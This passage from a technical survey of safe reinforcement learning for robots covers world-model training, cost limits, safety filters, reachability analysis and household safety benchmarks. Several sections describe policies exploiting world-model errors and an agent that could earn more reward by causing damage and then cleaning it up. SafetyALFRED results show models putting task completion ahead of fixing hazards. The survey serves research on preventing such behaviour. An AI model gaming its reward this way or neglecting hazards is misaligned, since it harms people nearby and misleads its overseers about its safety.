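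Training also makes only 20 to 100 policy updates, so the multiplier has little time to adjust and its starting value matters a great deal. If the average cost is 0.5, each update raises $\lambda$ by just 0.015.

### Results on SafeLIBERO

SafeLIBERO adds obstacles to tabletop tasks such as putting a bowl on a plate. Level I places an obstacle near the target object, and level II places it further away but in the arm's path. All the methods trained on level I only. Two of the comparison methods train in a world model for task success alone, with no cost: WMPO, and WoVR, which Jiang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) introduced in *WoVR*. The table gives safe success rates in per cent, with the four suites shown for level I:

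| Method | Spatial | Goal | Object | Long | Level I average | Level II average |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Imitation only | 22.5 | 73.5 | 26.0 | 34.0 | 39.00 | 43.38 |
| PPO, no cost | 28.0 | 73.0 | 27.0 | 31.5 | 39.88 | 43.25 |
| SafeVLA | 34.5 | 79.5 | 35.0 | 31.0 | 45.00 | 49.50 |
| WMPO | 41.0 | 71.5 | 37.5 | 29.5 | 44.88 | 46.12 |
| WoVR | 40.0 | 65.5 | 14.0 | 31.0 | 37.62 | 44.00 |
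| SafeDojo | 51.5 | 78.5 | 49.0 | 34.0 | 53.25 | 49.62 |

SafeDojo's lead of 8.25 percentage points over SafeVLA on level I comes mostly from completing more tasks. It succeeded in 64.50% of episodes, with or without a collision, compared with 54.25% for SafeVLA. About 17% of each model's successful episodes included a collision. Averaged across tasks, collisions occurred in about 27% of all level I episodes for SafeDojo, 29% for SafeVLA and 36% for the imitation model. SafeDojo also needed far fewer unsafe episodes than SafeVLA to learn this behaviour.

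SafeDojo's lead disappeared on level II. The gap between 49.62% and 49.50% is probably a single episode out of 800, since every task's result is a multiple of 2%, which suggests 50 episodes per task. SafeVLA collided slightly less often, in 24% of episodes compared with SafeDojo's 26%. SafeDojo still improved on imitation, so some of what it learned carried over to obstacles in new places.

Training in the world model brought no measurable gain on the level I long tasks, which require placing two objects in turn and are the tasks most like household chores. SafeDojo and the imitation model both had a safe success rate of 34.0% and an ordinary success rate of 45.0%.

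### Testing the parts, and a real robot

On a single level I task, the full SafeDojo system, with $\lambda$ starting at 0.3, had a safe success rate of 48%. Removing only the contact predictor lowered this to 38%, and removing only the success classifier lowered it to 3%. Keeping $\lambda$ fixed raised ordinary success from 60% to 68% but lowered safe success to 46%.

Changing the starting value of $\lambda$ had a larger effect than removing the contact predictor. Safe success was 38% when $\lambda$ started at 0.1, 58% at 0.2 and 26% at 0.6. SafeDojo uses 0.2, and its level I average includes the task used for this test, so some of its lead may come from tuning.

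The contact predictor uses the current scene and the planned actions, but not the frames that the world model generates for those actions. Adding information about these predicted states raised safe success by only two points and lowered ordinary success by two. Using the predicted states alone reduced safe success to 36%. For contacts within the next eight steps, the predicted states apparently added more noise than information.

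At the chosen starting value, the average predicted cost was 0.101, about half the budget. The developers state that this "does not establish satisfaction of the original CMDP constraint in deployment". The simulator results support this caution, since the finished policy collided in 28% of episodes on the task used for these tests. Brief contacts that add little to the cost and errors by the contact predictor could each explain part of the gap between the predicted cost and the collision rate. The training labels also record only whether contact occurred, so light and hard contacts count the same.

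The developers also tested the methods on real robot arms, with a box placed in the way, running each method ten times on each of five tasks. SafeDojo completed 70% of trials without touching the box, compared with 36% for SafeVLA and 10% for imitation. WoVR completed 66% of trials, but only 22% safely. The developers adapted SafeDojo to the real arms using 50 collision-free demonstrations per task and no examples of real accidents. Fifty trials per method is a small sample, but the gap between SafeDojo and WoVR is too large to plausibly be due to chance.

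### How prediction errors grow and how policies exploit them

A video world model bases each new chunk on frames that it generated itself, so an early mistake affects everything after it. Suppose each chunk adds an error of 1 millimetre to the predicted position of a glass and enlarges the existing error by 5%. After $K$ chunks, the error in millimetres is

$$\frac{1.05^K - 1}{0.05}$$

This gives about 66 millimetres after 30 chunks, the length of SafeDojo's shorter rollouts, and about 43 centimetres after 64 chunks, the length of its longest. Real errors also grow, though they don't follow such a simple formula. Jiang and colleagues compared generated videos with real recordings using a standard measure of visual difference. For their own model, the difference rose from 0.047 over 128 frames to 0.091 over 512. SafeDojo's contact predictor was also least accurate on the long tasks. Growing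 errors may explain why SafeDojo made no progress on those tasks, although SafeDojo includes no direct test of this.

Improving the policy also causes errors in the world model, because the policy learns to choose actions that are rare in the recordings. *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026) notes that a fixed simulator fails most often in the situations a changed policy reaches.

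Optimisation then favours the errors that make a plan look good. Suppose a planner compares ten plans, each with a true 10% chance of knocking over a glass, and its predictions are scattered around 10% with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points. The lowest of the ten predictions will be about 2.3% on average. The planner chooses that plan because of its error, and the robot is about four times as likely to knock over the glass as predicted. The gap grows as the planner compares more plans. Policy training can favour the same kind of error over thousands of rollouts. In one example from Jiang and colleagues, the world model showed a robot grasping an object successfully when the same actions failed in reality. Training on such a rollout would reward the failed grasp.

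WoVR reduces both kinds of error. It starts some rollouts close to the decisive moment, such as just before a grasp, so that the world model has fewer frames to predict before that moment. It also updates the world model partway through training with 1,000 new trajectories from the improved policy. Starting from a policy trained on one demonstration per task, WoVR raised success on long tasks from 13.8% to 35.8%, while WMPO brought no gain. However, collecting new trajectories requires acting in the real environment again, which can cause accidents.

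Another remedy is to estimate which predictions to distrust. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *HaWMPO*, train a network to score each eight-frame clip from 0 to 1 by how far it is likely to differ from reality. If the score is $H$, the clip's reward becomes

$$\hat R = (1-\alpha H)\,R$$

With $\alpha = 0.3$ and $H = 0.5$, the clip loses 15% of its reward. The method averaged 63.7% success on three suites of tabletop tasks, compared with 60.9% for a version of WoVR with a fixed world model. Applying the same formula to cost would be dangerous because it would make the least reliable predictions look the safest. A method that aims to prevent harm needs to be more cautious when its predictions are uncertain.

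*WoVR+* (October 2026) observes that existing methods for training robot policies in world models either don't explicitly address reliability or deal with only one cause of unreliability at a time.

### One limit across many possible worlds

Vignola, Lee and colleagues build that caution into the limit itself. Their method, described in *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026), keeps many models of how the world might respond, all plausible given the data so far. It chooses the policy with the highest predicted return on the average model, but the policy must meet the cost limit in every sampled model:

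$$J_C(\pi, f^m) \le d - \Delta \quad\text{for every model } f^1,\dots,f^M$$

Suppose three models predict costs of 2, 3 and 9 for a policy, and the budget is 5. The average prediction is about 4.7, so the policy would satisfy a limit on the average. It violates the joint limit because the third model's prediction exceeds 5. As the agent collects data, the models' predictions converge, and policies that once looked too risky may become acceptable.

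An agent that only visited situations where its models made similar predictions would learn little. The method therefore also requires each policy to visit situations whose total uncertainty reaches a minimum threshold, while staying within the cost limit in every model. Exploration ends when no policy can do both.

The margin $\Delta$ allows for the difference between the real world and the closest sampled model:

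$$\Delta = \zeta\,\frac{\sqrt{n}\;T^2\,C_{\max}}{\sigma}$$

Here $\zeta$ bounds the closest model's error at any step, $n$ is the number of quantities that describe the state, $T$ is the episode length, $C_{\max}$ is the highest cost per step and $\sigma$ is the amount of noise in the world. The margin grows with the square of $T$, so long tasks are much harder. With $n = 4$, $C_{\max} = 1$, $\sigma = 0.1$ and $\zeta = 10^{-6}$, the margin is 0.2 for 100 steps but 20 for 1,000 steps, which would use up most budgets. Reducing the margin requires a more accurate model, and therefore many more samples.

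Vignola and colleagues prove that, with high probability, every policy the method tries during learning keeps its average cost within the limit. Few methods offer any guarantee for the learning period, but this one depends on strong assumptions:

- The random noise in the world follows a normal distribution.
- The true dynamics differ from a known starting model by no more than a known amount, measured within a suitable class of smooth functions.
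- At least one policy meets the limit, with room to spare, in every model that is plausible at the start.
- The method draws enough samples for one of them to be close to the truth. The number required by the proof can be very large, although far fewer were enough in the experiments.

In simulated pendulum and cart-pole tasks, agents using the joint limit stayed safe throughout learning, while agents with a limit only on the average model exceeded the safety limit in both tasks. The researchers then tested a small remote-controlled race car that had to drive round a pile of tyres. They trained several neural networks on recorded driving, then let the car continue learning on the track. It improved and stayed within its cost limit, while a car that used only the average estimate had higher costs. The proof doesn't cover this version of the method, because neural networks replace the mathematical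 models. The car received motion-capture measurements instead of camera images.

Applying the joint limit to video would mean running several models the size of SafeDojo's for every rollout. Disagreement between the models would also miss errors they all share. If none of their training recordings included a glass table, they might all predict a clear path through one, and the policy would stay within the limit in every model.

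Even when the assumptions hold, the guarantee covers only average cost, so a single episode can still be very unsafe. *Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems* (2026) also warns that a world model's predictions can be plausible but too imprecise for safe decisions. A predicted video of a hand moving past a glass may look right even if the real hand would touch the glass.

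## Blocking unsafe actions before they are carried out

In the two-route example, a 1% limit on average harm still let the robot squeeze past the child on one trip in five. A *safety filter* checks individual actions instead. The policy proposes an action, and the filter estimates whether the robot could still continue safely afterwards. If not, the filter replaces the action with another, ideally the closest acceptable one. A filter that rejects any action with more than a 1% risk of harm would block the short route every time.

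The check has to look ahead, because harm can become unavoidable before anything has visibly gone wrong. A robot's hand moving fast towards a glass 2 centimetres away may be unable to stop before hitting it.

### Filtering during training or afterwards

A filter that runs during training prevents accidents and also changes the experience the policy learns from. Nikonova, Xue and Renz (2022), in *Don't do it*, wrote rules for five simple games, such as not moving up when a car is directly above. One version checked only the agent's random exploratory moves, which leaves the agent unprotected when it later follows its learned policy into an unfamiliar situation. Another version checked every move throughout training. The rules used object positions from the game's memory, so the agents didn't have to find the cars in an image.

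A policy trained with a safety filter may never learn to avoid unsafe actions itself. If a robot reaches for a glass and the filter moves its hand aside without a penalty, training does not discourage the reach, and removing the filter later would be dangerous. If the filter is added only after training, its corrections can take the robot into situations it did not encounter during training.

### Shields with a proof

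Hunt, Fulton and colleagues (2020), in *Verifiably Safe Exploration for End-to-End Reinforcement Learning*, built a filter, often called a shield, that works from images and protects the agent from its first training step. An object detector locates the dangerous objects, and a rule that the researchers verified with a theorem prover decides which actions are safe. Their simplest example concerns an agent moving towards a fixed obstacle at distance $g$. An acceleration $a$ is safe if

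$$2B(g-\epsilon) > v^2 + (a+B)(aT^2+2Tv)$$

where $v$ is the agent's speed, $B$ is its strongest braking, $T$ is the time until its next decision and $\epsilon$ is a margin for detector errors. The inequality means that the agent can accelerate at $a$ until its next decision and still brake in time. Suppose a robot moves at 1 metre per second, brakes at up to 2 metres per second squared, decides ten times a second and has a 5-centimetre margin. It may keep its speed if the obstacle is more than 40 centimetres away, but may accelerate at 1 metre per second squared only if the obstacle is more than about 46 centimetres away.

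When PPO proposes an unsafe action, the shield replaces it with a randomly chosen safe one. In four simple 2D environments, PPO alone took between 3,733 and 13,983 unsafe actions during training, while PPO with the shield took none. Final rewards were similar in three environments and much higher with the shield in the fourth, a cruise-control task.

One environment rewards the agent for clearing up messes. Hitting an obstacle removes it and creates new messes, so the agent can earn more by doing damage and then cleaning up. The shield blocks these collisions however much reward they would bring. Hunt and colleagues included tasks like this because they consider it a basic mistake to assume that the policy with the highest reward is safe. As an example, they say that a reward that must weigh a pedestrian's life against battery efficiency is very hard to tune.

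Their proof says that the agent stays safe throughout training, and that a learning algorithm that would otherwise find the best policy will find the best safe one. It requires four things:

- The detector's position errors never exceed a known bound.
- The agent starts in a safe state and always has a safe action available.
- The equations of motion cover everything the environment can do.
- The model of the agent's own actions is correct.

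Hunt and colleagues call these assumptions mild. That is fair for simple 2D worlds, but no one has a complete set of equations for what can happen in a more complex setting such as a kitchen.

### Learning which actions lead to failure

*Learning to be Safe* replaces the equations with a *safety critic*, a network that estimates the chance that an action eventually leads to failure:

$$Q(s,a) = I(s) + \big(1-I(s)\big)\,\gamma\,\mathbb{E}\big[Q(s',a')\big]$$

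Here $I(s)$ is 1 if the agent has already failed and 0 otherwise. The method, SQRL, trains the critic where failures do no harm, such as in a simulator. The agent then learns a harder task while rejecting any action whose estimated risk is above a threshold. If every action it considers is too risky, it takes the least risky one. A simulated four-legged robot learning to run faster fell about 5% of the time, roughly a third as often as one without the critic. When the task was to turn a cube with a robotic hand, SQRL dropped the cube least often, but an agent without the filter performed the task better.

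SQRL's safety guarantee assumes that the critic is exactly right and that its training covered every situation the agent will meet. The critic also discounts future failures. With $\gamma = 0.95$, a failure that is certain to happen in 50 steps scores only about 0.08, so a 10% threshold would allow the action.

A year later, *LS3* (Wilcox, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2021) had the agent learn which states are safe as well as which are dangerous. It compresses each camera image into 32 numbers and trains a classifier to recognise the *safe set*, the states from which the agent has previously completed the task. The agent plans several steps ahead and accepts only plans that are likely to end in the safe set and unlikely to break a constraint on the way. The set grows as the agent succeeds from new states.

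In a simulated task of pushing three blocks along a table, LS3 succeeded in 64.8% of training episodes, compared with 42.5% for a method that used demonstrations and a penalty. But LS3 also violated constraints more often, in 10.7% of episodes compared with 3.3%. Wilcox and colleagues think this is because the other agent succeeded less often and so spent less time near danger. Without its safe set, LS3 succeeded in 36.6% of episodes and violated constraints in 12.2%, so the set seems to have helped much more with completing the task than with safety.

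### Finding the point of no return

Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy (2025), in *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis*, adapted a method from control theory for finding the states in which failure has become inevitable. They train a world model on recorded behaviour and a classifier $\ell(z)$ that is positive for safe states and negative for failures. They then learn a value

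$$V(z) = \min\Big\{\ell(z),\; \max_a V(z')\Big\}$$

where $z'$ is the next state that the world model predicts. $V$ is the lowest value of $\ell$ that the robot will reach if it does its best to stay safe. Because the formula takes a minimum instead of a sum, a long safe stretch can't make up for one failure. If $V$ is negative, the robot will fail whatever it does. The filter hands control to a policy trained to keep $V$ high whenever the proposed action would bring $V$ below a small positive threshold.

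In one test, a simulated arm had to lift a green block from between two red ones, which it could touch and tilt but not topple. In a recorded failure, the classifier recognised the problem only at step 28, when the red blocks had fallen. $V$ turned negative at step 14, as they began to tip. The researchers then compared filters on a policy that had already trained with a penalty for toppling blocks:

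| Filter | Lifted safely | Toppled a block | Did neither |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 64% | 36% | 0% |
| SQRL critic, 10% risk threshold | 68% | 28% | 4% |
| SQRL critic, 5% risk threshold | 8% | 22% | 70% |
| Latent-space reachability | 80% | 20% | 0% |

In the 50 trials covered by each row, the new filter reduced failures from 18 to 10. This is promising, but the estimate is imprecise, and the filter still failed in one trial in five. Tightening the SQRL threshold mostly stopped the robot from doing its task.

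The researchers also trained a filter for a real robot arm handling an open bag of Skittles, using 1,300 recordings, including 150 demonstrations that ended in spills. When a person steering the arm pulled the bag up sharply by its closed end, the filter took over and prevented a spill, but it let them lift the bag by its open end. With an imitation policy that had learned to grip the closed end, the filter reduced failures by 63.6%. Without the filter, that policy often spilled about 85% of the bag. With it, all but one of the remaining spills were under 5%.

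Such a filter depends on its world model's predictions. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) gives the example of a simulated car whose training data contained no cases of it entering one of two forbidden areas. The world model predicted that a car driving into that area would jump to a safe place, so a filter could approve the manoeuvre.

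Their remedy is to treat unreliable predictions as failures. Several networks predict the next state, and the amount by which they disagree gives an uncertainty $u$. The filter then uses

$$\tilde\ell = \min\big\{\ell(z),\; \kappa(\epsilon-u)\big\}$$

in place of $\ell(z)$, where $\kappa$ is a positive scaling factor. If $u$ is above the threshold $\epsilon$, the result is negative and the filter steers away, even if the world model predicts no failure. Seo and colleagues report that this prevented failures in three image-based tasks in simulation and on a real arm. In one task, a person steered the arm in the block-stacking game Jenga, where the training data missed most of the ways the tower could fall.

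The threshold $\epsilon$ is set using separate recordings, so that familiar movements stay below it with a chosen probability, such as 95%. This limits false alarms but doesn't guarantee that the filter will catch any particular share of unfamiliar hazards.

### Correcting an action as little as possible

If a filter knows where an obstacle is, it can calculate the nearest safe action directly. A *control barrier function* $h(x)$ is positive in safe states and zero at the boundary. It could be the distance between the robot's hand and a glass. The filter requires

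$$\dot h(x) \ge -\alpha\big(h(x)\big)$$

where $\dot h$ is the rate at which $h$ changes and $\alpha$ sets how quickly the hand may approach. With $\alpha(h) = 10h$, the hand may approach at 50 centimetres per second when it is 5 centimetres away, but only at 10 when it is 1 centimetre away. The permitted speed shrinks with the distance, so in theory the hand never reaches the glass. At every step, the filter solves a small optimisation problem:

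$$u_{\text{safe}} = \arg\min_u \lVert u - u_{\text{policy}}\rVert^2 \quad\text{subject to}\quad \dot h(x) \ge -\alpha\big(h(x)\big)$$

Suppose the hand is 1 centimetre from the glass, and the policy outputs an action that would move it towards the glass at 30 centimetres per second and sideways at 20. The nearest acceptable action reduces the speed towards the glass to 10 centimetres per second and leaves the sideways speed unchanged.

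*VLSA* applies this to vision-language-action models with a filter called AEGIS. A vision-language model receives the instruction and an image and names the most critical obstacle. An object detector finds that obstacle in the image, and depth measurements turn it into 3D points. AEGIS discards the farthest 20% of the points as likely errors, keeps the largest cluster and fits the smallest ellipsoid around it. It fits a second ellipsoid around the robot's hand and uses the distance between the two as $h$. Correcting an action takes about a third of a millisecond.

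The developers prove that the hand won't hit the obstacle if the system identifies it correctly and both ellipsoids fully enclose what they represent. The proof doesn't cover the rest of the arm or any other obstacle.

On SafeLIBERO, adding AEGIS to the π0.5 model raised the share of collision-free episodes from 17.1% to 68.9%. Task success also rose, from 57.8% to 67.5%, partly because the robot no longer knocked over obstacles that then hid the target, but on the long tasks it fell from 54.3% to 46.3%. The developers attribute the remaining collisions to misidentified or badly located obstacles, point clouds that lost too many points, and contact with other parts of the arm.

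### A later test with the opposite result

Six months later, *SafeDojo* tested AEGIS with a different base model on the same benchmark, and safe success fell. Each cell shows the result without and with the filter:

| Measure | *VLSA*, both levels | *SafeDojo*, level I | *SafeDojo*, level II |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Collision-free episodes | 17.1% → 68.9% | 63.9% → 81.5% | 70.6% → 88.5% |
| Task success | 57.8% → 67.5% | 52.1% → 32.4% | 52.1% → 33.1% |
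| Safe success | not reported | 39.0% → 28.5% | 43.4% → 30.5% |

AEGIS reduced collisions in both studies, but in the later one it also stopped the robot from completing many tasks. In a level I task, putting a mug on a plate and a pudding beside it, the robot had no collisions with AEGIS, but its success rate fell from 38% to zero.

The base model explains part of the difference. SafeDojo's base model had trained on collision-free demonstrations and already avoided collisions in most episodes, so the filter had fewer collisions to prevent and more good actions to disrupt. The comparison on long tasks may also have been unfair to AEGIS. In two level I tasks where it never succeeded, its episodes averaged exactly 500 steps, which suggests a 500-step limit, while the unfiltered model averaged 532 steps on one of the same tasks. But even without the long tasks, average safe success on level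 I fell from 40.7% to 34.3% with the filter.

SafeDojo notes that filters like AEGIS need precise geometry and camera calibration, but it does not test whether errors in either caused the drop. Some of its results fit that explanation. When the robot had to put orange juice in a basket on level I, adding AEGIS lowered the share of collision-free episodes from 64% to 40%. A correctly placed ellipsoid should not make collisions more common, although the filter could have steered the arm into the obstacle while protecting only the hand.

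Interrupted movements are another likely cause. VLSA reports that robots avoided an obstacle, ended up higher above the table than in their training data and then behaved erratically. SafeDojo's base model chooses eight actions at a time, so if the filter changes the second, the remaining six are still based on where the model intended the hand to be.

SafeDojo found that AEGIS raised safe success on real robot arms from 10% to 16%. That is a difference of three trials out of 50, too few to establish whether AEGIS helps.

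A newer approach applies the constraint while the model generates an action instead of correcting the finished action. *Neuro-Symbolic Safety Guidance for Vision-Language-Action Models via Constrained Flow Matching* (English, Zheng and Ewetz, 2026) reports 84.0% collision-free episodes and 85.8% success on SafeLIBERO's object tasks, compared with 74.8% and 80.3% for AEGIS. With this method, the robot took about 306 steps per episode, compared with 201 for AEGIS, and on some tasks it averaged well above the 300-step limit in VLSA's tests. The extra time may account for some of the higher success rate.

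### What a filter can guarantee from images

When a filter relies on camera images, its guarantee depends on what the vision system detects. If the vision system misses a glass in 2% of episodes, the filter does not protect that glass in those episodes, even though its mathematics is correct. A wider margin helps with small position errors but not with missed objects, and it can make a task impossible. If a mug stands 4 centimetres from a glass, a 5-centimetre margin around the glass prevents the robot from picking up the mug.

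Hazards that nobody specified are even harder to block. AEGIS can pick out an obstacle that the instruction doesn't mention, but it checks only for collisions, so it would let a robot pour water over a socket. The Skittles filter prevents spills because people labelled examples of spills. Seo and colleagues' filter can avoid unfamiliar situations without such labels, but it responds to unpredictability rather than harm. Pouring bleach into a cup may be as predictable as pouring water, in which case the networks' predictions would agree and the filter would allow it.

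Language models can make new hazards easier to specify. *Vision-Language-Action Safety* describes RoboGuard, which uses a language model to turn written safety rules into formal constraints, though someone still has to think of the rules. Filters that check only the next movement can also miss harm from something the robot fails to do. If a robot walks away from a lit stove, each step may be safe, so the filter would have no reason to block any of them.

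## Keeping long tasks safe through subgoals, stages and decisive steps

Some harms, such as a stove left on, come from a whole sequence of actions. Long tasks also give ordinary mistakes more chances to happen. If each step carries a chance $p$ of harm, independent of the other steps, the chance of at least one harmful step in $T$ steps is

$$1-(1-p)^T$$

If each step independently has a 0.1% chance $p$ of causing harm, the chance of harm at some point is about 10% over 100 steps and 63% over 1,000. To keep that chance at 1% over 1,000 steps, $p$ has to be about 1 in 100,000.

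Harm is also harder to learn from in long tasks. A cost critic learns each estimate partly from its own estimate for the next state, so errors build up. If every step makes the estimate 0.01 too low, then without discounting, the estimate at the start of a 1,000-step episode is too low by 10, twice a budget of 5. And if the only feedback is a broken glass at the end, any of the 1,000 actions could have caused it.

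In a real home, the risk is rarely spread so evenly. A robot making tea might take 1,800 actions, of which only a few, such as pouring the water and turning off the hob, determine whether anyone gets hurt. If there are five such steps and the robot gets each one wrong 2% of the time, it causes harm in almost 10% of attempts, however well it performs the other 1,795. Some methods for long tasks therefore look for the decisive steps. Others divide the task into short stretches or keep a record of what the agent has already done.

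### Subgoals in safer places

In *Imagine to Ensure Safety in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*, Gorbov, Latyshev and Panov (2026) present ITES, in which a high-level policy sets a nearby subgoal every 20 steps. A low-level policy chooses each action and earns reward for getting closer to the subgoal. A 500-step episode therefore needs 25 high-level decisions. With a discount factor of $\gamma = 0.99$, a reward at the end keeps about 78% of its value over 25 decisions, but less than 1% over 500 steps.

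The high-level policy learns to propose subgoals that minimise

$$-Q + \beta_1 A - \beta_2 S + \lambda Q_C$$

Here $Q$ is the predicted return and $A$ penalises subgoals that are too far to reach in time. $S$ is a network's estimate of the probability that the subgoal is safe, and $Q_C$ is the predicted cost of the rest of the episode, weighted by a multiplier. Without $Q_C$, the policy sometimes chose safe places behind an obstacle, so the low-level policy had to find a long way round.

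A robot can take an unsafe route to a safe subgoal, for example by speeding up too much on the way. During training, the low-level policy therefore runs in a small world model for a random number of steps towards the subgoal, and the safety network scores the state it reaches. Scoring every simulated step made training less stable. Once trained, the policy acts without running these simulations.

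In two of the tests, a simulated four-legged robot had to walk through a maze within 500 steps, with a cost of 1 for every step it was too close to a wall. In a third, an arm had 100 steps to push an object to a target, with a cost for every step the object spent in a hazardous area. The table gives success rate and average cost. TD3 is an algorithm that learns from stored experience.

| Method | C-shaped maze (limit 25) | W-shaped maze (limit 200) | Pushing (limit 25) |
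|---|---:|---:|---:|
| ITES | 88% / 15.2 | 35% / 183 | 42% / 12.8 |
| SafeDreamer | 0% / 13 | 0% / 216.3 | 0% / 6.7 |
| Lagrangian PPO | 20% / 41.2 | 0% / 105 | 0% / 51.3 |
| Lagrangian TD3 | 13% / 133.5 | 0% / 128.7 | 5% / 54.7 |
| Lagrangian TD3 with intermediate goals | 38% / 83.6 | 5% / 154 | not reported |

SafeDreamer's robot mostly stood still in the C-shaped maze, so its low cost there doesn't show that it can navigate safely. The reward depended on the distance to the goal, but the walls forced the robot to move away from the goal first, so policies without subgoals got stuck.

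Much of ITES's lead therefore comes from having subgoals at all. HRAC, the hierarchical method it builds on, has no safety component, yet both HRAC and a version of it with a multiplier also succeeded about 90% of the time in the C-shaped maze. ITES's advantage there was a 42% reduction in cost. Most of that reduction seems to come from choosing safer subgoals, while the rehearsals lowered cost further and made it less variable.

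Gorbov and colleagues claim that ITES met its limits consistently across five training runs, but they report a cost of 15.2 ± 17.3 in the C-shaped maze, where the limit was 25. If 17.3 is the standard deviation across runs, at least one run must have exceeded the limit, because five costs between 0 and 25 with a mean of 15.2 can't vary that much. The limit in the W-shaped maze was loose enough that the robot could spend 183 steps too close to a wall and still meet it.

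ITES's policies take 24 or 30 numbers as input, such as positions, joint angles and velocities, rather than images. A designer must specify by hand how these numbers translate into subgoals, which the researchers name as a limitation, especially for visual input. Accidents also happen during training. The robot first takes 30,000 random steps, after which the safety network still detects only 20% to 30% of hazardous states.

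### Rules that depend on what has happened

Whether a subgoal is safe can depend on earlier events. For example, crossing lava in Minecraft is deadly unless the agent has built a bridge. *Progressive Safeguards for Safe and Model-Agnostic Reinforcement Learning* (Omi, Hasanbeig and colleagues, 2024) tracks such events with a finite-state automaton, a small diagram of stages connected by arrows. When the agent detects something relevant, such as wood or lava, the automaton moves along the matching arrow to the next stage.

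Their first example is a simple grid world inspired by Minecraft. At the start, touching lava leads to a violation stage that has no way out. If the agent collects wood and takes it to a workbench, the automaton moves to a stage in which lava is safe, because the agent could now build a bridge. The reward depends on the stage:

$$R = \begin{cases} r_{\text{violation}} & \text{in a violation stage}\\ r_{\text{task}} & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

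The policy receives the current stage along with its observation, so it can treat the same patch of lava differently before and after visiting the workbench. This is the same fix as recording whether the front door is locked when the robot must lock exactly one of two doors.

The designer also relaxes the rules during training. The first automata forbid all contact with lava and with creepers, Minecraft's exploding monsters. Once the agent has learned to obey, a new automaton permits lava after the workbench, and a later one permits creepers after the agent has gathered the materials for a sword. The agent starts each new stage from what it learned in the previous one, so it begins with some caution.

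Agents trained this way earned about as much reward as agents with no safeguards and broke the rules far less often. Agents trained only with the final, most complicated automaton earned less reward and broke the rules more often than those trained gradually. The second comparison is more informative because the two groups differed only in whether the automaton was introduced gradually.

Omi and colleagues then tested the method in VizDoom, a research platform built on Doom, where the agent saw only first-person colour images. The agent had to avoid lava until it picked up a shield, and avoid opening the door to an enemy until it had both a shield and a weapon. Over ten runs, the method matched the reward of ordinary reinforcement learning and had the fewest violations of the four methods tested. The results appear only as graphs, so it is hard to say exactly how large the advantage was.

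They also present a proof that the best policy is the safest one whenever the violation reward is lower than the task reward, but they treat the task reward as the same at every step. Suppose an agent can wait safely and earn nothing, or collect 10 points with a 5% chance of a violation, after which it loses 1 point per step forever. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the total penalty for a violation is 100 points, so collecting the reward is worth about 5 points on average and the best policy takes the risk. The size of the penalty does matter, and in VizDoom a larger one led to significantly fewer violations during training.

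Someone has to write the automaton, and the agent has to detect the events in it. A mistake about an event can be worse than a mistake about a single image, because its effect lasts. If the agent wrongly registers that it has picked up the shield, lava stays permitted for the rest of the episode. If that error had an independent 0.1% chance of happening at each step, it would happen in 63% of 1,000-step episodes.

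### Starting on easier levels

Another kind of gradual training keeps the rules fixed and makes the task harder. Tomilin and colleagues trained an agent with PID control of the multiplier for 100 million steps on each of HASARD's three levels in turn. They compared it with an agent that spent all 300 million steps on level 3. The default budget for both tasks is 5.

| Task, tested on level 3 | Reward, level 3 only | Reward, all levels in turn | Cost, level 3 only | Cost, all levels in turn |
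|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Remedy Rush | 6.65 | 18.82 | 3.89 | 4.90 |
| Collateral Damage | 11.46 | 15.32 | 5.29 | 5.22 |

On Remedy Rush, the agent that started on level 3 left some of its cost budget unused and collected little, which fits the researchers' view that easier levels keep an agent from becoming overcautious. Longer training doesn't fully make up for skipping those levels, since 500 million steps on level 3 alone gave a reward of only 13.51 in the benchmark's main experiments. On Collateral Damage, the same amount of training on level 3 alone gave a reward of 14.51 with cost just inside the budget, so the easier levels mostly saved time.

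Tomilin and colleagues chose these two tasks because the agent's performance differed greatly between levels, which made the method more likely to help. The method also requires easier versions of the task in which the agent can learn the right habits. A designer can build these in Doom, and could probably build them for a simulated kitchen, but an open world isn't already divided into levels of difficulty.

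### What counts as a violation in household tasks

Two benchmarks measure different aspects of single decisions within household tasks. *IS-Bench* has 161 simulated tasks with 388 safety risks. The agent picks from 18 ready-made skills, such as opening a cabinet or wiping a plate, and a plan uses 2 to 15 of them. These steps are much larger than the arm movements in the earlier examples.

Each safety condition applies either before or after a particular risky action. A stained plate must be clean before the agent puts an apple on it, and a stove must be off after the agent uses it. The simulator counts a violation when the condition is not met at the right time. An agent that wipes the plate after putting the apple on it fails, even though the plate ends up clean. An episode is a safe success only if it reaches the goal and meets every condition that applied.

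About three quarters of the conditions apply after the risky action, and models meet those much more often. GPT-4o met 81.5% of them but only 16.7% of the conditions that apply beforehand. One likely reason is that a model can infer from its past actions that the stove is on, but has to detect a stain from the scene itself. When the prompt listed every condition, GPT-4o's safe success rate rose from 33.8% to 67.5%.

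Violations also differ greatly in severity. Nearly a third of the conditions concern collisions and tripping, typically because a door was left open, and each counts as much as a fire hazard.

*SafetyALFRED* (Torres-Fonseca, Deng and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a model fixes an existing hazard, such as a phone lying in a sink where a knife is about to be washed. The model sees frames from a prepared run and the correct actions so far, then chooses the next action, but it does not control a robot. At a hazard, only the prescribed corrective action counts as a success, so a failure means that the model left the hazard in place, not that it caused harm.

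Models were much better at recognising hazards than at correcting them. With a text description of the scene, Gemini 2.5 Pro identified 92.5% of hazards when asked about them, but corrected only 60.1% while carrying out a task. From images alone, it corrected 33.1%. The open model Qwen3-VL-32B identified 57.2% with descriptions, but corrected only 19.7% with descriptions and 10.3% from images alone. When there was no hazard, it chose the right action 80.7% of the time with descriptions, so a general inability to plan doesn't explain the failures. Torres-Fonseca and colleagues conclude that the models prioritise finishing the task. These are 2025 models, and newer ones may do better.

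### Rewinding to the step that mattered

If a model usually knows what to do but fails at a few decisive steps, training can concentrate on those steps. Lee, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *SafeBranch*, let Qwen3-VL-32B attempt IS-Bench tasks and collect its own mistakes. In one task, the robot has soaked a paper towel and is about to wipe the dust off an electric fan that is still running. Their method then works as follows:

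1. The simulator's safety conditions flag the violation, either before the action or, for something like a tap left running, at the end of the episode.
2. GPT-4o finds the step responsible, if that isn't already clear, and writes a short correction.
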